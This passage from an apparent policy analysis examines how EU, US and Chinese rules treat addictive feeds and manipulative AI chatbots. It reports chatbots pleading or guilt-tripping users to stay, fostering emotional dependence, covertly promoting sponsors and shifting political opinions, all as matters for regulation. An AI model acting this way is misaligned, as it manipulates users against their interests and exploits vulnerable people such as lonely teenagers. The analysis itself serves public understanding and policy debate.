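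The companion's technique is easier to classify because messages that make users feel guilty about leaving, or imply that the chatbot will suffer, use emotional pressure to influence a decision. The European Commission's examples of psychological harm include a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. But the guidelines place a companion outside the ban if its human-like design makes it more engaging but is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Two apps with similar designs could therefore be treated differently because of their effects.

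An authority would need much more evidence than De Freitas's results provide. The most effective farewell message kept people in the conversation 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. If it worked equally well every night for a year, it would add only about eight hours. An authority would have to show that the app caused something worse, such as lasting dependence. Kirk's month-long trial found more attachment but no measurable damage to emotional health.

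The European Commission says that loneliness is not a "specific social or economic situation", because anyone may experience it. An app that exploits an adult's loneliness can therefore break the law only if it meets the conditions of Article 5(1)(a). Article 5(1)(b) also protects lonely children because of their age.

The ban leaves out manipulation that does only minor harm. A chatbot that secretly promotes a sponsor's novel may well be deceptive, but someone who buys the novel and dislikes it has not suffered significant harm. The ban would probably also leave out flattery that makes people slightly less willing to apologise and manipulation that slightly shifts political opinion, unless an authority could show serious harm to a group. The ban also doesn't require providers to publish evidence about their systems' effects, so an authority may not know that it has a case.

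### Duties that start at 45 million users

The DSA deals with this lack of evidence by making the largest services investigate themselves. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates each service, which then has four months to comply. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports 28 designated services.

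Article 34 requires these services to assess their systemic risks at least once a year. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections. They may come from a service's design, its algorithms or how people use it. A provider therefore has to consider whether its feed causes teenagers to lose sleep, even though nobody intended that effect.

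Article 35 then requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, such as changing the recommender system. Independent auditors check compliance every year, although the companies choose and pay them. Approved researchers can ask for internal data, which could help fill gaps in the evidence on slow harm. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

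Article 38 requires designated services to offer, for each recommender system they use, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. The option need not be the default or a chronological feed of accounts the user follows. An endless, autoplaying list of the country's most popular videos would qualify. The option gives people some control over what a company infers about them, but it is a weak remedy for compulsive use.

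Smaller platforms have fewer duties. Article 28 requires platforms that minors can use, except those run by the smallest companies, to give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, notes that the Commission's guidelines on this duty recommend that features contributing to excessive use be off by default. The guidelines are not binding, but the proposed KIDS Act would turn some of them into rules.

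### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The European Commission first applied the DSA's risk duties to addictive design in April 2024, when it opened a case over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos. That August it accepted TikTok's binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU. In 2026 it issued preliminary findings on the addictive design of the main TikTok app, Instagram and Facebook. Its main decisions on the two companies in 2026 were:

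| Date in 2026 | Company | Subject | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| 29 April | Meta | Children under 13 on Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary finding |
| 10 July | Meta | Addictive design of Instagram and Facebook | Preliminary finding |
| 6 November | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding |
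| 30 November | Meta | Tools for reporting illegal posts and appealing decisions | Binding commitments |
| 3 December | Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding |

A preliminary finding is a formal accusation, and the company can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision on either of its 2026 preliminary findings on addictive design.

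The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) covers endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised ranker. The Commission accuses TikTok of ignoring signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for many parents. It wants TikTok to change the basic design, for example by phasing out endless scroll and adding effective breaks.

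TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

The case against Meta is similar. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night, and teenagers can easily dismiss even the time limits it sets for them by default. The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and endless scroll by default and to make its ranking depend less on engagement. Allcott's experiment gives some support to the complaint about time limits, because limits that were hard to override reduced use.

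The November finding against TikTok concerns the ranker's choice of videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission considers that repeated exposure can harm vulnerable adults and minors. Isola (2026) notes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the finding has implications for other very large platforms with similar feeds. The Commission is still investigating the same effect on Facebook and Instagram.

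To show a breach of Article 34, the Commission has to prove only that TikTok assessed a serious risk inadequately. It does not have to prove that the company made a particular teenager ill, as a plaintiff in an injury lawsuit would. This standard suits slow harm, which can rarely be proved for one person. Demanding a particular redesign under Article 35 is harder to justify, because the measure must be proportionate and nobody has tested how much removing endless scroll would improve teenagers' health.

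The legal basis of the Meta finding is also "contestable", according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), which describes the decision as largely strategic and symbolic. Articles 34 and 35 do not mention autoplay or endless scroll. A DSA recital refers to interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions, but recitals help courts interpret duties and cannot create them. The Commission's reading seems reasonable, since a duty to protect mental well-being would mean little if it excluded the app's design, but the courts may have to decide.

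Enforcement can also be slow. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in May 2024 and took almost 26 months to reach a preliminary finding on addictive design. Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that meaningful reform needs binding design rules as well as individual cases.

The Commission has completed other cases on narrower subjects. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), Meta's commitments of November 2026 will remove wording that the Commission called "emotionally manipulative" and let users reach reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Compliance with a click limit is much easier to judge than whether a feed is too engaging.

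### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026) reports that it was the first chatbot designated under the DSA. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI has four months to prepare, so the additional duties begin around the end of December.

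ChatGPT qualifies because it can search the web and answer with links to its sources. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, explains that the chatbot now searches without needing to be told to, and that the Commission called it a "hybrid service". She thinks the Commission was right to consider what people can do with a service today instead of how its maker originally marketed it. The AI Act does nearly the opposite, using a provider's own materials to determine the risk tier.

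The category still fits ChatGPT poorly. A search engine ranks other people's pages, whereas ChatGPT writes an answer, so it is less obvious which information it has promoted. The right to an option without profiling is also hard to apply. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that letting users turn off memory might satisfy Article 38, since using past conversations to shape answers should count as profiling. But even with memory off, a user may reveal an illness, a job and a political opinion in one conversation, and the chatbot will use all of them in its next reply.

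A larger uncertainty is how far the risk duties extend beyond search. Someone may confide in ChatGPT about a divorce without it ever running a search. OpenAI could argue that such a conversation is not part of a search engine. The Commission could reply that it designated ChatGPT, and that a duty to consider users' mental well-being would miss most of the danger if it covered only answers with links. This reply seems stronger, because the same system handles both kinds of conversation and users can't easily separate them.

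Classing ChatGPT as a search engine also leaves its users without some protections. Article 25 of the DSA bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, and Article 28 requires services to protect minors, but both apply to online platforms. A service that is only a search engine has neither duty, although it must still assess risks to minors under Article 34.

The advertising rules may reveal more about covert influence. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe a week before the designation, and will have to publish a record of them. Advertisers can suggest which topics and conversations their advertisements should appear beside. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the record to include these suggestions, which would show whether a company had asked to appear next to conversations about health problems. OpenAI might object that the DSA requires this information only when an advertisement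 targets particular groups of people.

### Harmful manipulation as a model risk

The AI Act also regulates the models that chatbots run on. Providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the Commission can designate other models.

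Providers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, sets out one way to meet these legal duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code that year, while Meta refused.

Under the code, every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It places particular emphasis on long conversations and on influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

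A signatory must work out how its model could cause such harm, measure the relevant abilities, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and add safeguards where the risk is too high. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for four tasks within the company: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

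This approach fits political persuasion fairly well, because a provider could run experiments like Hackenburg's before release to measure how much a model changes people's opinions. The approach fits emotional dependence less well, because a companion that makes one person miserable is not strategically targeting a population. A provider could still treat widespread dependence as a risk to public health, which the Act's definition of systemic risk includes. But dependence is not one of the code's four named risks, so whether it is treated as a systemic risk depends largely on the provider's judgement.

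The computing threshold is also a poor guide to these harms. A standard estimate of the computing used to train a language model is:

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Kirk's team built its relationship-seeking chatbot on Llama-3.1-70B, which has 70 billion parameters (adjustable numerical values) and which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Training it therefore took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, yet the chatbot measurably increased people's attachment. Hackenburg's team similarly made a small open model about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o. Feed rankers usually fall outside these rules because they are not general-purpose models.

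For the largest chatbots, the model duties and the DSA may overlap more than they seem to. According to a recital of the AI Act, when a model is part of a designated service, its provider should normally count as meeting the corresponding model duties through the DSA's risk management, unless there are significant risks that the DSA does not cover. However, Lena-Maria Boswald of the think tank interface told AFP that the DSA could widen the scope of OpenAI's existing duties, BNN Bloomberg reports. This is most likely for mental well-being, which the DSA names explicitly.

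### A companion app with two million users

A smaller companion app can fall outside most of these duties. Suppose an app has two million users in the EU, many of them teenagers, and runs on a model the size of Llama-3.1-70B. The app is far below the DSA's threshold for systemic risk assessments, and the model is below the AI Act's computing threshold. If the app only offers private conversations, it probably isn't an online platform either. If users can publish characters for others to talk to, it might be an online platform, and would then have to protect minors under Article 28 of the DSA.

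The manipulation ban would apply to the app regardless of its size. A national authority could act before anyone died, since the ban covers harm that is reasonably likely. But it would need evidence that the app's techniques were making users seriously dependent or putting them in danger. Most of that evidence would be in private conversations on the company's servers. The DSA would not require the company to give researchers access to those conversations or to assess the risk.

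## Rules triggered by design features, age or injury

Most EU duties don't apply to the companion app with two million users because they depend on a service's size, its stated purpose or the computing power behind its model. Other rules apply because of a design feature, such as autoplay or a chatbot saying it misses its user. Some apply because of a user's age or because someone has already been injured.

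Two of the most detailed sets of rules are European Commission proposals, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026 and the Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026. Neither is law, and the European Parliament and the Council may change or reject any of their provisions. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in provisions that create duties. The Digital Services Act (DSA) mentions behavioural addictions only in a recital.

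### Feeds and chatbots under the KIDS Act

Article 9 of the KIDS Act would bar social media and video-sharing platforms from designing or running their services in ways "intended or likely" to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. According to Galissaire, the features it names include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications designed to pull minors back, rewards for posting, and benefits that users lose if they don't return regularly.

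An authority could prove a breach by showing either that the provider intended to encourage excessive use or that the design was likely to encourage it. An internal message about increasing teenagers' use after midnight would be evidence of intention. Without such a message, data on how long teenagers scroll at night could show the design's likely effect. In either case, the provider's description of its product would matter little, and the authority would not have to prove that a particular child became ill.

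Article 14 covers AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. According to Roeingh, providers would have to:

- avoid features and behaviour that simulate a relationship in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies"
- by default, not use information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it
- assess the risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small companies would not have to do the monitoring
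- not switch on a chatbot automatically inside a social network or game, or encourage minors to use it there

Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as human friends to minors. The text of the EU Kids Act is narrower than her statement. It targets simulated relationships likely to make children dependent and does not ban companionship itself.

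The AI Act's supervisory authorities would enforce the chatbot rules, and the DSA's would enforce the rules on platforms. A chatbot's risk tier would not change, but its provider would have to assess risks before release, which the AI Act mostly requires only for high-risk systems. Lawmakers can therefore give providers of low-tier systems some of the duties that apply to high-tier ones without reclassifying the systems.

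Roeingh points out that Article 14 does not expressly address how companies train their models, although training can produce the agreeable, human-like behaviour that fosters attachment. This gap may matter less than it seems because the article covers a system's behaviour, so a provider whose chatbot fosters attachment could break the rule whatever caused that behaviour. But an authority that cannot inspect the training may find it harder to order an effective remedy.

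The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports the decision to put AI companions and general chatbots under the same rules, but calls for those rules to be clearly defined and independently verified.

### Manipulative interfaces and off switches

The Digital Fairness Act would protect adults as well as children. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) calls the Act's name a misnomer because it would cover ordinary shops as well as websites.

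Article 10 would forbid businesses from running online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares this with the DSA's similar ban, which applies only to online platforms. The new ban would apply to any business with an online interface, so it would cover ChatGPT as a search engine and companion apps that offer only private conversations.

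An annex lists ten practices that would be illegal in all circumstances, and the European Commission could add more without a new law. According to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), one of them is repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision. This might cover a companion app that keeps pleading with its user to stay after they have said goodbye, because the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision, even if the user pays nothing. But the company could argue that one plea is not a repeated attempt, or that a chatbot's words are not part of its interface.

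Article 17 covers addictive features, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that companies would have to let users turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use or could reasonably be foreseen to have that effect. Foreseeable compulsive use would therefore be enough to create a duty, whatever the system's risk tier under the AI Act.

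The proposal also has rules for AI agents that act on a consumer's behalf, for example by buying a train ticket. An agent might never show its user the seller's page, so a ban on manipulative pages would not by itself stop the agent from favouring a seller that pays the agent's provider. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when they deal with agents.

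Breaking any rule in the proposal's digital chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice, so an authority would not also have to prove that the practice distorted consumers' decisions. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover for infringements that affect much of the EU, but it would need new enforcement powers, which Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, describes as a separate reform. The rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force.

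Before the proposal came out, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that such a law would duplicate existing rules on manipulative design and addictive features. Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that deceptive design is often already illegal, but says it has spread anyway. Her reply is convincing for the ten listed practices, because an inspector can check for a fake notification far more quickly than a court can decide what is unfair. It is less convincing for the general ban, which will still need the case-by-case assessment that has worked badly so far.

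### Companion laws in California, New York and China

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot partly by what it can do. The law applies if a chatbot gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts chatbots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. A general assistant that also chats about a user's divorce could therefore count as a companion chatbot in California, even if its provider sells it for office work.

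Operators must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for referring people to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break and must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

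New York's law has applied since 5 November 2025. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a conversation on personal matters. Operators must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts, and must tell every user that they are not talking to a human, at the start and at least every three hours of continued use. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but the law does not let users sue.

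The two state laws are easy to enforce because an inspector can check whether a notice appeared, but they may achieve little. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night will never see the three-hour reminder, and people who know they are talking to an AI can still become attached to it. The suicide procedures seem more useful because they apply to the conversations in which a bad reply could do the most damage.

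A stricter California bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he thought it could amount to a total ban for minors. His concern was reasonable, since no company can guarantee that a language model will never produce a harmful reply. A limit on how often such replies occur would have been easier to meet and to test.

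China's interim measures on human-like AI services have applied since 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate human personality and ways of communicating to interact with people emotionally. A December 2025 draft told providers not to design services with the goal of replacing social contact or inducing dependence. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a safety assessment once a service had 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The final measures bar providers from offering minors virtual relatives or romantic partners.

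The draft's assessment threshold of 100,000 monthly users is far below the DSA's 45 million, so it would cover the companion app with two million users. But China's rules are part of the state's control over online content, and a duty to monitor users' emotions gives a company, and potentially the authorities, very private information.

### Liability after an injury

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems that people use online, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but does not have to prove that the company was careless.

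A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, so a provider could not defeat a claim just by showing that it never intended its chatbot to be a confidant. The provider can also be liable for defects that arise after release through updates or the system's learning, as long as it still controls the system. Versions already on the market remain covered by the 1985 directive unless the provider substantially modifies them.

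Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. Depression could therefore qualify, but a year of tiredness or a slightly changed political opinion would not.

Because the evidence is usually on the company's servers, a court can order the company to disclose it once the injured person has presented a plausible case. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The company can try to disprove this presumption.

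The second presumption ties compensation to the AI Act's tiers. Providers of high-risk systems must meet many safety requirements, and breaking one could help an injured person win their case. Providers in lower tiers have few such requirements, so their users will be able to rely on the presumption less often. The KIDS Act could change this for children if lawmakers adopt it and courts accept its design rules as product safety requirements.

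Companies will probably argue that a chatbot's answer is information and not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the Court held that the advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A recital of the new directive likewise excludes information, such as the content of media files and e-books. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot generates its advice for one person and can ask about their circumstances first. Courts have not yet decided whether that makes the answer part of how the software works.

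In the United States, state law governs design-defect claims. Many states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The alternative might be the same companion chatbot without pleas for the user to stay, or a feed that stops at midnight. Under one of California's tests, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

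Claims about a product's design can avoid Section 230. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents whose sons died in a high-speed car crash sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed users' speed. The court reasoned that the claim was about Snap's own design and did not depend on what anyone posted. The recent verdict against Meta and YouTube was based on much the same approach.

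Liability works badly for harms that have many causes. If a product multiplies the risk of an illness by R, the share of its users' cases that the product caused is roughly:

share caused = (R − 1) / R

Suppose 200 of an app's users would have developed depression anyway, and the app raises the number to 300. R is then 1.5 and the share is one third. For each of the 300 people, the chance that the app was responsible is one in three, below the "more likely than not" standard of an American civil court. On statistics alone, all 300 would lose, although the app caused 100 of the cases. Chat logs or medical records could raise the probability for some of them. If the app instead tripled the risk, all 600 would win on the same reasoning, including the 200 who would have become ill anyway.

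### The triggers compared

| Rule and status | Trigger | Timing | Who it protects | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIDS Act, Article 9 (proposed) | Features intended or likely to encourage compulsive use | Before anyone is injured | Minors, and users whose age the provider has not established | The intention or the likely effect |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed) | Simulated relationships likely to create dependence; memory | Before release and during use | Same | Likely dependence, or a missed duty |
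| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate | During use | All consumers | The likely effect, or a listed practice |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Features that foreseeably encourage compulsive use | During use | All consumers | Such a feature without an off switch |
| California's SB 243 (in force) | Ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | During use; damages after an injury | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | A missed duty, and for damages an injury it caused |
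| New York's companion law (in force) | Design that simulates a sustained relationship | During use | All users | A missing notice or procedure |
| China's interim measures (in force) | Human-like emotional interaction | Before release and during use | All users, with extra rules for minors | A missed duty |
| Product Liability Directive (products from 9 December 2026) | Injury | Afterwards | People whom a defective product injures | Defect, damage and causation, with some presumptions |
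| US design-defect law (in force) | Injury | Afterwards | People whom a defective design injures | A defective design that caused the injury |

All of these rules can apply even if the provider has not declared a harmful purpose. Those that apply earliest require the least proof, but they also restrict designs that may turn out to be harmless. Liability does not restrict companies in advance, although the prospect of a large award may make them more careful. Apart from California's right to sue, it is also the only route here that would normally compensate a family for a death.

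### Attachment, dependence and memory

Article 14 of the KIDS Act requires providers to predict dependence, although researchers have no agreed definition of it. Roeingh points out that emotional engagement is what makes a companion chatbot comforting to a lonely teenager. He sees warning signs in a chatbot that acts upset when a child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people.

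Providers could test for all of these signs without defining dependence, by running thousands of simulated conversations and counting how often each one occurs. It is harder to assess a chatbot that shows none of them and is kind to its users every night. Researchers would have to follow those users for months to find out whether the chatbot creates dependence. They could not ethically expose children to a design they expected to be harmful, and results from adults may not apply to a 10-year-old.

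Monitoring after release would help, but small companies would not have to do it. Under the EU's usual definition, a small company has fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €10 million. Such a company could easily run a companion app with two million users. Exempting it saves money for a business that may have little to spare, but also removes the duty to monitor where monitoring may be the only source of evidence.

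The proposal's safety exception to its limits on memory is hard to apply. A chatbot cannot predict which of a child's remarks will matter later, so a cautious provider might keep everything and call it a safety record. A better rule might let the provider keep only a short note of specific dangers and use it only for safety. The limits would also make chatbots less useful for homework, because a chatbot would start each session with no record that a pupil struggles with fractions.

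Kirk's trial also found little evidence that memory increases attachment. Privacy may be a stronger reason to limit memory, since a companion that stores everything a child says builds up a detailed record of the child's fears.

### Adults and the burden of switching off

Most of the KIDS Act's protections end at 18, but adults brought several of the lawsuits over delusions and provide some of the best evidence of unwanted use. An adult who becomes dependent on an AI companion would have to rely mainly on the Digital Fairness Act's off switch, the AI Act's manipulation ban or a claim after an injury. Adults are entitled to form attachments that others consider unwise, which is a good reason to treat them differently. That reason is weaker when the company has hidden or exploited what creates the attachment.

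The Digital Fairness Act's test of vulnerability would include adults who have suffered a misfortune serious enough to impair their judgement, so a recently bereaved person might qualify. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, notes that tiredness, distress or loneliness can also change how people respond to commercial pressure, but ordinary loneliness may not be serious enough to meet the test.

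Her main objection is that users have to switch off attention-maximising features themselves. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off for everyone by default, but rejected this partly because it would disrupt business models and people's experience of the services. Among consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58 percent preferred to opt in to such features. That figure is weak evidence of what the general public prefers, because people who answer such consultations are not a random sample.

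Allcott's experiment supports parts of both positions. Most participants chose to limit their use, so many people would probably welcome the switch if they saw it. But the minority who have little trouble stopping would gain almost nothing from losing autoplay. A company could instead ask each user once, with neither answer preselected. This would respect both groups, although the wording of the question could still steer people. Domínguez de Olazábal warns that badly designed controls could become as irritating as cookie banners, which could then become an argument for weakening the law.

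Parents would also have more to do. The KIDS Act sets no minimum age for chatbots but requires tools that let parents control access for children under 13. In 2025 members of the European Parliament proposed a stricter rule for teenagers, a minimum age of 16 for AI companions unless parents agree, according to the Parliament's *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*. But in the French survey that Galissaire describes, only 32 percent of parents felt they had enough support to guide their children's use of generative AI, and 42 percent said they had none.

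An expert panel that advised the Commission thought providers should keep the main responsibility, as Health Policy Watch's *Youth Social Media Restriction Gains Critical Momentum in European Union* reports.

### Checking users' ages

The KIDS Act would generally ban social media accounts for children under 13, allow parent-supervised accounts at 13 and 14, and let teenagers open their own from 15. Its design rules would apply to everyone unless the provider had established that a user was over 18. This avoids a weakness of SB 243, under which some duties apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor, so operators can benefit from not knowing. However, adults would have to prove their age or accept a service designed for children.

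Software that estimates age from a face or from behaviour would mean fewer people have to show a document, but it makes mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a service has 90 million adult users and 10 million minors. If the software recognises 95 percent of the minors and wrongly classes 10 percent of the adults as minors, it will miss 500,000 minors and restrict 9 million adults, who would then have to prove their age some other way.

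A document check is more accurate but can link someone's identity to their most private conversations. In *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*, the European Commission promises age checks that preserve privacy. This is technically possible because a separate organisation can confirm that a user is over 18 without passing on their name. People would still have to trust both that organisation and the AI service, and some who most need anonymity may stay away.

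Children can also get round age limits. In the French survey, 16 percent of 11- and 12-year-olds regularly used AI companions, although most of these services restrict access for under-13s. In its report, quoted in The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*, the expert panel warned that overly restrictive rules could move risks to less regulated services, but it also thought that bans could change social norms even if poorly enforced. Design rules that also apply to adults would still protect a child who lies about their age.

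### Free speech

American courts may limit the rules states can impose. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as protected expression, but left open whether this extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. That question matters for engagement ranking because the company may have no opinion about the posts it promotes.

A California law restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent agrees. In September 2025 a federal appeals court left most of the law standing while the case continued, but blocked its requirement to hide like counts from minors by default. The court considered that this requirement depended on the content the platform displayed. Rules about when platforms can send notifications should be easier to defend, because they apply regardless of a notification's content.

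Rules for chatbots are more open to legal challenge because chatbots produce little besides speech. A rule requiring a short factual notice that the user is talking to an AI is likely to survive, because courts often accept such disclosures. A rule like Article 14, which could stop a chatbot from telling a child that it missed them, would probably face a much harder test in the United States. States could argue that they are regulating how a product behaves towards children, while companies would argue that users have a right to hear what the chatbot generates. The Garcia case settled before any final ruling on this question.
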